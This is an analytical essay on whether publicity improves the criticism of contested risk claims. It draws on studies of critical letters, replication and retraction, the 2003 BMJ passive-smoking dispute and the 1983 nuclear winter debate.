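# Does publicity improve the criticism of a contested risk claim?

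## The question and what counts as better criticism

Many warnings of danger begin among specialists and later reach the public through newspapers, books, broadcasts or campaigns. The wider audience may include people who can find mistakes the specialists missed, but also people who attack or defend the warning for political or commercial reasons without examining it. It is therefore unclear whether publicity improves the criticism of a disputed warning, though scientists and editors already act on guesses about the answer.

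In 2013 the Canadian ecologist Mark Vellend submitted to *Nature* a large meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. Its finding went against a core tenet of conservation biology about the loss of species. According to *The Science Police*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the first reviewer argued that the paper's "large policy implications", and the way the media might interpret it, called for a higher standard of acceptance. The paper later came out in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The reviewer treated likely press coverage as a reason for caution, but one could argue that a finding that bears on policy needs more people trying to refute it, and that many of them would hear of it through the press.

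### Definitions

A contested risk hypothesis is a claim, disputed among qualified people, that something may cause serious harm. A proponent argues for the hypothesis, and a critic argues against it or its evidence. Popularization means deliberately presenting a claim to people outside the specialist field, through the press, books, broadcasts or campaigns. A paper that has only appeared in a journal has not been popularized, even if anyone can read it.

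Rigorous criticism names a specific claim, gives a reason that would count against that claim if true, and allows others to check it. "The authors counted the same field plots twice" is rigorous even if a check shows that they didn't, while "The models are unreliable" is not, because it names no specific claim. The *Nature* reviewer's worry about the media isn't rigorous criticism either, since a newspaper's misreading of a result has no bearing on whether the result is right. Much rigorous criticism takes the form of a critical letter, a short article criticising a paper that the same journal has already published.

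Disconfirming work is new data, a reanalysis or a model that could have shown the hypothesis to be false, whether or not it did. Vellend's meta-analysis counts, and would have counted even if it had supported the tenet. Opponents sometimes do such work together in an adversarial collaboration, where they agree in advance on what would count as evidence and produce a joint study or text.

A motive attack is an objection to the funding, interests or character of the people who make a claim, with no argument about the claim itself. Such attacks take little effort and seem to work. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) showed science claims to 439 college students and, in a second experiment, to 199 adults. Each claim came with an attack on its empirical basis, on the scientist who made it, or on both. The personal attacks may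 have affected readers' attitudes as much as the attacks on the evidence did, and an alleged conflict of interest may have had as much effect as alleged fraud. So the number of people who change their minds about a warning is a poor measure of the quality of the criticism.

### Count, share and uptake

"Better criticism" can mean at least three things: a larger number of rigorous criticisms (count), a larger fraction of all responses that are rigorous (share), or rigorous criticisms that lead someone to change a claim (uptake).

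Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quiet release of a warning draws 20 responses, 8 of them rigorous, and a public release of the same warning draws 1,000, 30 of them rigorous. The public release draws more rigorous responses, but their share of the total falls from 40% to 3%.

| Invented figures | Quiet release | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 20 | 1,000 |
| Rigorous criticisms (count) | 8 | 30 |
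| Share of responses that are rigorous | 40% | 3% |
| Rigorous criticisms expected in a random ten responses | 4 | 0.3 |
| Chance that a random ten contain none | under 0.1% | about 74% |

The number of rigorous objections rises almost fourfold, but their share of all responses falls from 40% to 3%. Specialists who can dismiss a bad response in a minute would spend about sixteen hours on the 970 bad ones, and would end up with 22 more of these objections than the quiet release produced. In most fields, that would be worth the time. A legislator or newspaper reader who looks at ten responses is worse off, because about three times in four none of the ten is rigorous, and the reader may reasonably conclude that no rigorous criticism exists.

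Real readers do not sample at random, which probably makes their position worse. The US National Academies' research review *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) warns that people may think most people hold a view simply because others voice it loudly and often.

Uptake can change independently of both. Suppose the proponents revise four points after the quiet release but only two after the public one, because corrections are harder to make in front of reporters than among colleagues. The count has then nearly quadrupled, from eight to 30, while uptake has halved. Publicity could just as easily raise uptake, since proponents may find it harder to ignore an objection that newspapers have printed. Duplicates can also inflate the count. If all 30 public critics noticed the same arithmetical slip, the public release produced one useful objection, while the quiet release may have produced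 eight.

### Two predictions

One prediction is that popularization raises the amount of rigorous criticism and disconfirming work. A larger readership is more likely to include someone who knows something relevant. For example, a statistician who never reads nutrition journals may spot a fault in a diet study from a newspaper account. Research money also tends to follow public concern, and it pays for data and models that nobody would have funded while the claim was obscure. Specialists have more reason to reply, too. A scientist who thinks an obscure paper is wrong can ignore it, but once ministers quote it, silence can look like agreement. The National Academies accept a version of this argument, saying that healthy debate can strengthen science by challenging its claims and creating pressure for better evidence.

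However, scientists have less incentive to reply than it seems. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, found that scientists fear their colleagues' judgement when they speak to policymakers or the public. Some censor themselves or say nothing. The study also found that people could read silence as advocacy, so scientists do not escape a public dispute by keeping quiet.

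The rival prediction is that popularization mostly adds bad responses, which crowd out the good ones. The National Academies describe how a debate once confined to scientists and a few onlookers grows to include officials, companies, celebrities, the media and organised interest groups, many with strong opinions on whether the science is adequate. Few of these people have the training to make an objection that anyone could check.

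Some people who respond to a risk claim also have something to lose. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, give as a potential example of harmful dissent the research funded by tobacco companies that cast doubt on whether smoking causes lung cancer. Such responses are hard to classify because a company can pay for real data as well as for insults. The National Academies say that organised interests have promoted polarisation in several documented cases, meaning that opinion on a factual question came to divide by political or group identity.

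Group loyalty can produce the same sorting without anyone paying for it. The National Academies report a 2012 American survey that asked half its respondents whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals, and 48% answered "true". The other half got the same statement preceded by "according to the theory of evolution", and 74% answered "true". Many people evidently knew what the theory said but would not say it was true. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* suggests that such loyalty can explain public opposition to some findings, because people who identify strongly with a group write comments discrediting research that threatens it, and other readers may believe them. It also cites an experiment on nanotechnology in which uncivil blog comments, without any new facts, made opponents think the technology riskier and supporters think it safer.

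Both predictions can be true if the number of worthwhile objections rises while their share of all objections falls. The predictions conflict on uptake, and on whether the number rises at all when specialists spend their working hours answering worthless objections.

### Mill's case for open discussion and Kitcher's objection

The classic argument for inviting criticism from everyone is in *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong about it, though everyone can be wrong. He distinguished between presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it and assuming it true in order to prevent the attempt. In his view, human judgement deserves trust only because people can correct their errors through experience and discussion. They need both because few facts are clear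 without interpretation. He noted that even the Catholic Church hears a "devil's advocate" before it declares anyone a saint, and he concluded that our best-founded beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

Mill wrote that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging. Taken literally, that puts the share with something useful to offer at about 1%, lower than in the invented example above. Mill's case therefore depends on the count and on uptake. The hundredth person must be free to object, and someone must listen.

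Mill's argument is also a case against suppression, not for popularization. Anyone can already try to refute a hypothesis printed in a specialist journal. To get from "nobody may forbid the discussion" to "proponents should take the claim to the press", one must also assume that capable critics will not turn up without publicity. That is a factual claim, which the argument does not establish.

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher objected to applying Mill's argument to science. He read Mill as defending people's freedom to work out the beliefs that shape their lives, with religious belief as the model. On that reading, nothing follows directly about research. Kitcher also thought defenders of open debate were too optimistic in tending to assume that "truth will out". His main example was the dispute over *Sociobiology*, the 1975 book in which the biologist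 E. O. Wilson gave Darwinian explanations of human social behaviour. Critics called its conclusions unwarranted and politically dangerous, and Wilson appealed to free inquiry in response.

Kitcher considered research on the hypothesis that members of some disadvantaged group are naturally less suited to a sought-after role. He argued that the group would lose public support and standing if people came to believe the hypothesis, but would gain almost nothing if the evidence went against it, because old prejudices do not shift. He called this a political asymmetry. There is also an epistemic asymmetry, because people give the hypothesis more credit than the evidence warrants. If the evidence will very probably be indecisive, a reliable method would put the probability of the hypothesis near 0.5, while most of the public would put it near 1. The research then has a high chance of harming the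 group and no real chance of helping it. Its expected value for the group is negative, and Kitcher concluded that scientists should not pursue it.

An obvious objection is that Aristotelians could have used the same reasoning to stop research on the motion of the Earth. Kitcher answered that Galileo and Darwin opposed what nearly everyone believed, so their audience was biased against them, whereas modern claims of natural inequality contradict official opinion but agree with what many people privately think. He still did not call for a legal ban, as a reviewer for the Carnegie Council noted, because a ban would strengthen the suspicion that someone was hiding a truth. In *Two Millian Arguments*, Eigi argues that no restriction is necessary. Eigi holds that the philosopher Helen Longino's account, in which knowledge comes from free critical dialogue, could deal with the problems that troubled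 Kitcher.

Warnings about diet or climate fit Kitcher's political conditions poorly, since they do not single out a disadvantaged group in the same way. The epistemic part of his argument applies to them more easily. An audience that hears "even odds" as "nearly certain", or as "nearly refuted" where an industry has encouraged doubt, will not reliably side with the better argument. In a 2010 essay in *Science*, Kitcher called it an "absurd fantasy" that citizens with little background could decide complex technical matters responsibly from a few five-minute exchanges or a handful of articles. This is a strong objection to using public opinion to judge a contested risk hypothesis, but a much weaker one to using publicity to recruit critics, because the critics who matter need not persuade the public.

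### Whether anyone should restrain bad dissent

In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann conclude that targeting dissent as an obstacle to policy is "misguided and dangerous", even though they grant that companies and think tanks have funded dissenting research to create doubt and stall regulation. Their conclusion is a reason for caution about screening out any bad objections that publicity brings in along with good ones.

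Their later book, *The Fight against Doubt* (2018), looks for a test that would separate harmful dissent from useful dissent and finds none. Furman's review of the book points out that a rule against financial interests would have excluded Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety who had investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change who had investments in alternative energy. Tests for bad faith and for credentials fail in a similar way. De Melo-Martín and Intemann look to trust instead, because a society that trusts its scientists can tolerate a good deal of bad dissent. Their opening case is Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who mistrusted mainstream AIDS science, partly because he suspected racism, and turned to fringe scientists. Furman puts the number of avoidable deaths that resulted at 330,000.

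Furman doubts one of their remedies, which is to create more avenues for public criticism. Many value judgements in science are built into technical choices. For example, a layperson needs a fair knowledge of economics to see the value judgement in how a measure of consumer prices weights different households. This is also a reason to doubt that more readers will make criticism more rigorous, at least when those readers come from outside any related field. Nash (2018), in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, disagrees with de Melo-Martín and Intemann on policy, arguing that leaving dissent alone has its own dangers and that targeting it is sometimes the best option available.

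Their failure to find a test matters for measuring criticism, whichever side is right about policy. If funding, sincerity and credentials cannot separate good objections from bad, objections have to be judged by their content. A reanalysis that an oil company paid for counts as disconfirming work if it could have shown the hypothesis to be false, while a professor's sneer at a rival's funding counts as a motive attack. The same rule applies to proponents. *Establishing a taxonomy of potential hazards associated with communicating medical science* describes how people who explain medical evidence in public are often accused of being "shills" for drug companies, and a proponent who makes that accusation against a critic has not answered the critic.

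### The problem of inference

Contested risk claims about nuclear winter, global warming, dietary fat, genetically modified maize, unreliable research, teenagers' social media use and misaligned AI have all become famous. These claims are not a random sample, because journalists and campaigners choose ones that are alarming, surprising or politically useful. Such claims would probably attract more objections of every kind than other claims, even if they stayed in the journals.

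Suppose the invented figures describe two different claims, a dull one that stayed quiet and drew 8 rigorous criticisms, and a provocative one that became famous and drew 30. A simple comparison would put the effect of publicity at 22 criticisms. But if the provocative claim would have drawn 20 without any publicity, the true effect is only 10, less than half that estimate. Nobody can observe the 20, because the same claim wasn't also released quietly.

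Rigorous criticism can also cause publicity, because a fierce dispute among specialists makes a good news story. Historians seldom study publicised warnings that were later forgotten, so the record tends to leave out cases where publicity drew no criticism worth recording. The National Academies say that science-related controversies "offer few neat comparisons", and that much of what researchers understand about them comes from historical records, case studies and other descriptive work.

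Two kinds of comparison still help. The first follows a single claim before and after its popularization. This holds the claim fixed, and if its proponents chose the date of a press conference or a book, we can check whether the number and kind of objections changed soon afterwards. A change that began earlier, or that matches the general growth of the field, is poor evidence that publicity had an effect. The content of the later objections also matters. A newspaper probably prompted an objection that quotes its version of the claim, but an objection that depends on data from a satellite launched that year might have come anyway.

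The other comparison is between a widely publicised claim and a little-publicised one of similar age, subject and quality. With thousands of papers researchers can do this statistically, though they can match papers on field and year much more easily than on how provocative they are. For a single famous warning, the nearest equivalent is a neighbouring hypothesis that got little attention outside the journals, or the same hypothesis in a country where it caused less stir. The National Academies note that climate change is controversial in the United States and not in Europe, while the reverse is true of genetically modified food. Scientists in both places read the same journals, so a difference in public argument is hard to attribute to the evidence. The shared journals also make it harder to compare the quality of specialist criticism, because a critical letter provoked by a quarrel in one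 country is available to readers in the other.

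## What happens to scientific papers that attract attention

Researchers have studied thousands of papers to compare those that attracted attention with those that did not. They usually measure attention by citations in later papers, and sometimes by news stories and posts on X (formerly Twitter). The results are only indirect evidence about famous warnings, because most of these papers don't warn of any danger and citations reflect attention from scientists rather than the public. But the samples are far larger than any set of historical cases.

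### Which papers draw critical letters

For *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024), Chen, Murray and colleagues collected more than 3,000 critical letters from *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) and the journals of the American Physical Society, and linked each letter to the paper it criticised. They excluded leading medical journals, where most letters comment on practice rather than criticise research, and any paper that its journal later retracted (formally withdrew).

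Researchers ranked each criticised paper by its citations in the first three years, against papers from the same journal, field and four-year period. If critical letters were distributed at random, the average rank would be the 50th percentile. It was 67.7 in *PNAS*, 67.0 in *Nature* and 66.2 in *Science*, but only 58.7 in *Physical Review A* to *E* and 54.2 in *Physical Review Letters*. Attention and formal criticism are therefore correlated, though much less strongly in specialist physics journals than in general ones.

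Even a prominent paper will probably never draw a letter. The *PNAS* sample had about one letter for every 135 papers. If a paper's chance of drawing a letter rose in direct proportion to its citation rank, the papers that drew letters would have an average rank of about 67, close to the real figure. The most cited paper would still have only a 1.5% chance of drawing one.

The three-year count includes citations that came after the letter, since *PNAS* accepts letters only within six months of a paper's publication. The letters are unlikely to have raised that count, though, because Chen and colleagues found almost no sign that a letter changes how often people cite the paper it responds to.

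One exploratory check comes closer to measuring popularization. Criticised papers were more likely than similarly cited papers from the same journals to have at least one tweet or news story, and they were over-represented among the most tweeted papers. Citations alone cannot explain that difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that coverage may bring a paper more readers, and more critical ones, or that provocative topics may attract journalists and critics independently. To explain the broader link between citations and criticism, they favour the view that attention itself invites scrutiny. Editors may also prefer to print letters about popular papers, and the team had no data on rejected letters.

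The letters seem to have been worth printing. One member of the team read 214 of them and counted a letter as valid if it cast doubt on at least one factual claim in the article it criticised. By that test, 95% of the *Science* letters, 90% of the *Nature* letters and 73% of the *PNAS* letters were valid, although the paper also gives 65% and 75% for *PNAS* elsewhere. New evidence, such as a reanalysis or new data, appeared in 68% of the letters in *Science* and *Nature* and 38% of those in *PNAS*. One *Nature* letter reran a study of COVID-19 restrictions with different settings and found that the estimates depended on them. A complaint that a study of AI breast-cancer screening had withheld its data and code did not count as valid, because it did not dispute the study's results. No second reader checked these judgements, and the physics letters were too terse for a non-physicist to classify.

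### Whether the criticism reaches anyone

To measure the effect of a critical letter, Chen and colleagues paired each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal and field, of similar age and with a similar number of citations when the letter appeared. They compared how much each paper's citations grew over the next three years. In four of the five groups of journals, they found no significant difference. In *Physical Review A* to *E*, the criticised papers may have gained slightly more citations than their matches. Researchers whose papers were criticised also kept publishing and being cited much as their peers did.

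The most likely reason is that few people see the letters. Of the later papers that cited a criticised paper, only about 10% in the general journals and 15% in the physics journals also cited the letter, and those figures fell over time. The people who cited both tended to work on closely related topics. Readers from distant fields, who were least able to spot the fault themselves, were apparently also the least likely to learn of the criticism. Machine learning has a similar case. *Position* (2025), which argues that the field's conferences should set up a track for refutations, describes a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model). The critique has 2% of the original's citations.

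Citations are an imperfect measure of uptake, because a scientist may cite a flawed paper for its method or quietly drop a claim after reading a letter. But so few later authors mentioned the criticisms that most probably did not know of them.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from psychology, economics and general science journals whose experiments had been repeated by three large replication projects. Papers whose original results were not reproduced received about 16 more citations a year than papers whose results were, and the gap persisted after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

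A larger study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), found some correction. It compared citations of 228 psychology papers after a failed replication with the number predicted from each paper's earlier trend. Citations were about 14% lower than predicted, and the gap grew with time. Other changes in psychology during those years, such as new methods, could account for some of the gap. The two studies are compatible, since a paper can lose a seventh of its citations and still have more than its rivals.

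### Faster retraction, but more citations afterwards

Retraction is the most drastic way for a journal to take up criticism, because the journal disowns the whole paper. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined 15,461 retracted articles from 2012 to 2021 to test whether journals retracted articles faster when they had received heavy coverage, defined as at least nine news mentions, two blog mentions or four posts on X before the retraction.

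The researchers matched each heavily covered article with three retracted articles that had no coverage. They used coarsened exact matching, which sorts articles into bands on each characteristic, compares only those in the same bands and discards the rest. Matched articles came from the same field and appeared within two years of each other. Their journals were within 20 percentile points of each other in citations, as were their most cited authors.

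Journals retracted articles with heavy news or X coverage significantly sooner than the matched articles. The difference for blogs was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. But the team did not match articles on the reason for retraction. Mistakes accounted for 60.9% of the retractions with heavy news coverage and 32.0% of those without coverage. Journals retracted articles for mistakes after 783 days on average, compared with 1,142 days for falsification and manipulation. Weighting the average delay for each reason by how common it was in each group gives roughly 880 days for the covered articles and 990 for the others. The mix of reasons could therefore produce a gap of about 110 days even if coverage had no effect on speed.

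The sample also contains only papers that journals eventually retracted, so we cannot use it to determine whether coverage makes a flawed paper more likely to be caught, or how often a public outcry puts pressure on a sound one.

Coverage after retraction did not seem to stop people citing the article. Zheng and colleagues found that yearly citations rose significantly for articles with at least four news mentions after retraction, by a factor of about 1.9 relative to matched articles with none (a coefficient of 0.650 on a logarithmic scale). The difference lasted about three years before it became indistinguishable from noise. The corresponding effects for blogs and X were small and not statistically significant. The study did not separate citations that warned readers about the retraction from citations that relied on the article, so the rise could mean either that correction worked or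 that it failed. Timing may be part of the problem, since online attention to a flawed paper has often run out before the retraction, according to *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025).

Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) give a more hopeful answer in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* In their computer model, people pass on news of a retraction only to those who have already heard the original claim. A late retraction works better than an early one in the model, because by then more people have heard the claim and have a reason to care. To test this, they compared 5,256 retracted papers with unretracted papers from the same journal, year and discipline that had the same number of citations up to the retraction.

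In the five years after retraction, the papers that had been cited most beforehand lost the most citations compared with their matched papers. Their percentage losses also tended to be larger, though some differences between neighbouring groups were not significant. Each additional 100 citations before retraction was associated with about 20 more online mentions around the time of the retraction.

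This is compatible with the finding about news coverage, because citations to a prominent paper can rise after its retraction and still be fewer than the paper would have received if it hadn't been retracted. Memon and colleagues measured that shortfall, while Zheng and colleagues compared retracted papers only with each other.

### Who responds when anyone can

Editors screen critical letters, so published letters cannot show what share of all responses is rigorous. A 2003 dispute in the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) gives a rare look at unscreened responses. James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat had analysed data on 118,094 Californian adults followed from 1959 to 1998, focusing on 35,561 who had never smoked and whose spouses' smoking habits were known. They concluded that the results did not support a causal link between secondhand smoke and death from tobacco-related disease, though they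 could not rule out a small effect. The tobacco industry had helped fund the work, and the *BMJ* put "Passive smoking may not kill" on its cover.

Anyone with internet access could reply on the journal's website. Ungar and Bray (2005), in *Silencing science*, classified 134 replies from the first six weeks, 83 of which were negative. They sorted the negative replies by the writer's expertise and by target, and a reply could have several targets.

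| Target of the negative reply | Experts (20) | People with a professional stake (44) | Laypeople (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper, with a recognisable argument | 15 | 13 | 5 |
| The tobacco industry or the authors' ties to it | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| The journal or its editor | 1 | 24 | 11 |
| Media coverage or harm to anti-smoking work | 3 | 21 | 8 |

Three quarters of the experts gave an argument against the paper, compared with about 30% of those with a professional stake, such as doctors and campaigners, and 26% of laypeople. Half of the experts and half of those with a professional stake attacked the funding. The experts almost never attacked the journal, but more than half of everyone else did.

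Experts wrote 20 negative replies, 15 of which contained an argument. Other writers added 63, of which 18 contained an argument. Their replies more than doubled the number that contained an argument, from 15 to 33, but lowered the share from 75% to 40%. This fits the idea that a wider audience produces more arguments but also a larger share of replies without one. However, the coders recorded only whether a reply contained an argument, not whether the argument was sound or new.

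Unlike scientists who publicise a warning, Enstrom and Kabat denied a risk in their paper, so most of their critics were defending an established warning, and some worked for organisations whose campaigns depended on that warning. People also had more reason than usual to bring up funding because of the tobacco industry's history. Scientists with no commercial backer who published an alarming paper might face fewer attacks on their motives, or attacks from a different group.

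The critics were reacting mostly to the journal's own presentation and to the coverage they feared would follow, rather than to actual newspaper coverage. Ungar and Bray found coverage in only 60 newspapers worldwide, nearly all of it in the first week, and several major papers ignored the story. The critics' anger pushed the *BMJ* to take the unusual step of publishing the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, which gave later critics more to check. The share of substantive replies apparently rose once most people had lost interest. Another 19 replies arrived between mid-July and the following January, and all of them dealt with technical issues.

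### What correlation can establish

If papers that attract attention draw more criticism, the reason could be that publicity recruits critics or that those papers are weaker. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers accept less reliable evidence when a result is interesting. They point out that specialists who bet on the replications were good at predicting which papers would fail, even though other specialists had accepted those papers for publication. Many published claims are open to criticism, since *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) found that only 151 of 274 replicated. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's explanation is still speculative. They say that their data do not establish causes, and in psychology alone the difference in citations between papers that replicated and papers that did not was small and not significant.

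Criticism written before a paper is published provides better evidence of a common cause. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, used language models to analyze the correspondence between reviewers and authors for 8,000 papers in *Nature Communications*. Papers that later received more citations had drawn stronger objections and better comments from reviewers, and had needed more revision. The link was strongest when the objections concerned a paper's central ideas or its claim to novelty.

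Citations that came later cannot have caused those objections. Something about the papers, perhaps the importance of their claims, probably attracted both demanding reviewers and later readers. The reviews may also have improved the papers, which led to more citations. Either way, the results of Jiang and colleagues suggest that some of the link between attention and critical letters would exist without publicity. The same selection problem affects famous warnings.

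The correlations are evidence against the strongest version of the pessimistic prediction, that attention drives away more specialist criticism than it attracts. If that were generally true, we would expect the most cited papers to receive fewer critical letters than the rest, but they receive more. The correlations don't test a weaker version, that good objections increase but bad ones increase faster, because none of the large studies counted bad objections.

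Journals could test this more conclusively by promoting papers chosen at random and comparing how many objections the promoted and unpromoted papers receive. This is practical, since Zheng and colleagues cite a randomised study in which cardiology journals promoted some of their articles on Twitter and those articles gained more citations. Critical letters would be harder to study because they are rare. At the *PNAS* rate of one for every 135 papers, a trial would need more than 6,000 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the rate.

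## Nuclear winter, from 1983

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that, after a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to cool the Earth's surface severely for months. Specialists examined a draft of the claim for about seven months before its proponents took it to the public, so we can compare the criticism it drew before and after that.

### How smoke would cool the ground

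Nuclear explosions over cities would start very large fires. Soot in the smoke would absorb sunlight but let most of the ground's infrared heat escape to space, warming the upper air and cooling the surface. Levi and Rothman (1985) call this an inverse greenhouse effect in *Nuclear winter*, a review for *Physics Today*. Rain normally washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within a few weeks. But sunlight heats sooty air and makes it rise, and smoke that gets above the rain clouds can stay up for months or years.

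The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published the first calculation of the lost sunlight in 1982, in the environmental journal *Ambio*. They did not estimate temperatures. Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, a paper in *Science*, did. Their baseline was a war of 5,000 megatons, equal to 5 billion tons of TNT. They estimated the smoke by multiplying four quantities, with roughly these values according to Levi and Rothman:

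| Where the fires burn | Area (km²) | Fuel burned (g/cm²) | Fuel that becomes fine smoke | Smoke left after immediate rain | Smoke (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | 500,000 | 0.5 | 3.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Inner cities | 12,000 | 10 | 2.3% | 50% | 14 |
| Outer cities | 228,000 | 1.5 | 4.5% | 75% | 115 |

The total is 210 million tonnes. All these inputs were uncertain, and Levi and Rothman thought the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 318 million.

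Spread over the whole Northern Hemisphere, 210 million tonnes of smoke would have an absorption optical depth (τ) of about 1.6. When the Sun is directly overhead, the fraction of sunlight left after absorption is e^(−τ), here about 20%. When the Sun is 60 degrees from overhead, the light crosses twice as much smoke and only about 4% gets through.

The team calculated temperatures from the loss of sunlight using a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air. The model assumed that the smoke spread instantly and evenly, and it ignored winds and the heat stored in the oceans. In the baseline war, the temperature fell by about 30 °C within 20 days. The team estimated that the oceans would reduce this fall to about 21 °C in the middle of continents (30% smaller) and 9 °C near coasts (70% smaller). For many wars of several thousand megatons, Turco and colleagues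 reported that land temperatures could reach −15 to −25 °C. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* later confused these temperatures with falls in temperature.

### Review before the publicity

The team circulated a long draft in March 1983, and other scientists discussed it at a review meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April. One of the most thorough early tests came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983) completed an internal report there, *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*, on 15 August. They thought that cities might hold half as much fuel per square centimetre as the draft assumed, and that the share of fuel turning into smoke might be as little as 0.5%, rather than the assumed 5%. They also listed reasons the effects could be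 larger, such as weaker rainfall leaving more smoke in the air.

With 208 million tonnes of smoke, Livermore's two-dimensional model gave an average cooling of 5 to 10 °C over land in the Northern Hemisphere, and perhaps several times more in the middle of continents. The laboratory used almost the same amount of smoke as the *Science* paper, so most of the gap between its average and the 30 °C fall probably came from the climate models. Tarter and colleagues still described their results as in "qualitative accord" with the draft. This counts as disconfirming work because the model could have shown trivial cooling.

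One criticism led to a correction. Michael MacCracken, a leader of the Livermore study, told Brian Martin, a social scientist who analysed the dispute in 1988, that the draft had the density of smoke wrong by a factor of two. Livermore's report gives the density as 2 grams per cubic centimetre in the draft and 1 in its own study. At the lower density, the same mass of smoke makes twice as many particles of a given size, which block about twice as much light. After receiving comments, the draft's team corrected the density and cut its baseline war from 10,000 megatons to 5,000. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted cold stayed the same.

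The new baseline was close to what other groups were using, including Livermore's 5,300 megatons, which makes the change seem less convenient than it first looks. The first magazine article already used the 5,000-megaton war, so the team had made the change before the public launch.

### The public launch

Carl Sagan, an astronomer famous for presenting the television series *Cosmos*, described the hypothesis in *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983), published on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a Sunday supplement that went to more than 10 million Americans. A conference opened in Washington the next day, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. Martin also lists press conferences, television appearances and meetings with members of Congress, and estimates that many tens of thousands of dollars or more went on public relations. The campaign may also have been lucky. According to Reason's *Nuclear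 Winter* (1985), one person involved thought that reporters back from the American invasion of Grenada had run out of news and needed another story.

The *Science* paper appeared on 23 December, almost eight weeks after the *Parade* article. Sagan (1983) was already arguing in *Foreign Affairs* that winter for cuts that would leave only a small percentage of the world's strategic weapons, and he cited the paper as "in press".

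Sagan told *Parade* readers that land temperatures in the baseline war would drop to −25 °C and stay below freezing for months. He said that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results and still argued only over "points of detail". He also admitted that the team might have left out something important and that the effects might be more modest. A difference between 30 °C and an average of 5 to 10 °C is more than a detail, but Sagan may not have known about it because Livermore had marked its report as not for outside distribution.

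Tarter and colleagues had expected the research groups to present their results together at a scientific meeting in December. That would have put the different estimates side by side from the start. Instead, most people first learned of the hypothesis from one team's figures.

### Criticism of the physics

The best criticism after the launch came from people who were already working on the problem. Covey, Schneider and Thompson used a three-dimensional model that included winds and found that temperatures in the middle of continents could fall well below freezing within days at any time of year. They published these results in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* on 1 March 1984, only four months after the *Parade* article, so they had probably started the work before the article appeared.

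By 1986 two of them, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, had concluded that "nuclear autumn" was a better name for the likely effects, but they objected when people took this as a rejection of the basic hypothesis. Many of the later studies found less cooling than the original paper. Scouras, Ice and Proper report in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) that the improved models of the early 1990s still predicted an average cooling of 10 to 20 °C over land.

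Others criticised the claim that a small war would be enough to cause nuclear winter, and anyone with the *Science* paper could check their objection. The paper had included a 100-megaton attack on city centres that produced months of freezing temperatures, and Sagan told *Parade* readers that the threshold for nuclear winter was "very low". Levi and Rothman calculated that the attack would have to burn about a tenth of the urban area of roughly 1,000 cities, or nearly every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed world. The paper's team had also doubled its estimates of the fuel in city centres and of the area they cover, and more than doubled the net amount of smoke from each tonne of fuel. Together these changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke as the baseline assumptions.

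The objection seems to have had some effect. Martin notes that later researchers dropped or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold. He cites, among other works, a 1986 book whose authors included Turco and Ackerman from the original team and MacCracken from Livermore. Proponents therefore revised a prominent claim after the publicity, although people still used the 100-megaton case as a debating point.

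The dispute also led to new measurements. Researchers sampled smoke from a deliberate forest burn in Ontario in August 1985, and Science Musings (1986) described scientists flying several aircraft through the smoke of a large fire to measure how much sunlight it blocked. The General Accounting Office, in *Nuclear Winter* (1986), called the hypothesis plausible but found that research had so far produced little information about how fire and smoke affect sunlight.

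### Criticism from opponents

Martin distinguishes the researchers who refined the models from opponents such as Edward Teller, the physicist who helped found Livermore, and S. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist. He says these opponents stressed the uncertainties and built no models of their own. Teller wrote in *Nature* that the possibility of nuclear winter "has not been excluded", a much weaker claim than calling it false. Livermore staff helped him write the article, according to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a repost of a National Security Archive account.

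A critic does not need a model to make a good objection. Some opponents said that soot particles would clump together, that rain would remove more of them, or that sunlight would come through gaps in the smoke during the first weeks. These objections were specific and testable, and later models could include the processes they described. Other opponents compared the smoke with volcanic dust, which had caused only mild cooling in the past. This was also rigorous criticism, although it failed. Proponents replied that soot absorbs far more sunlight than dust does.

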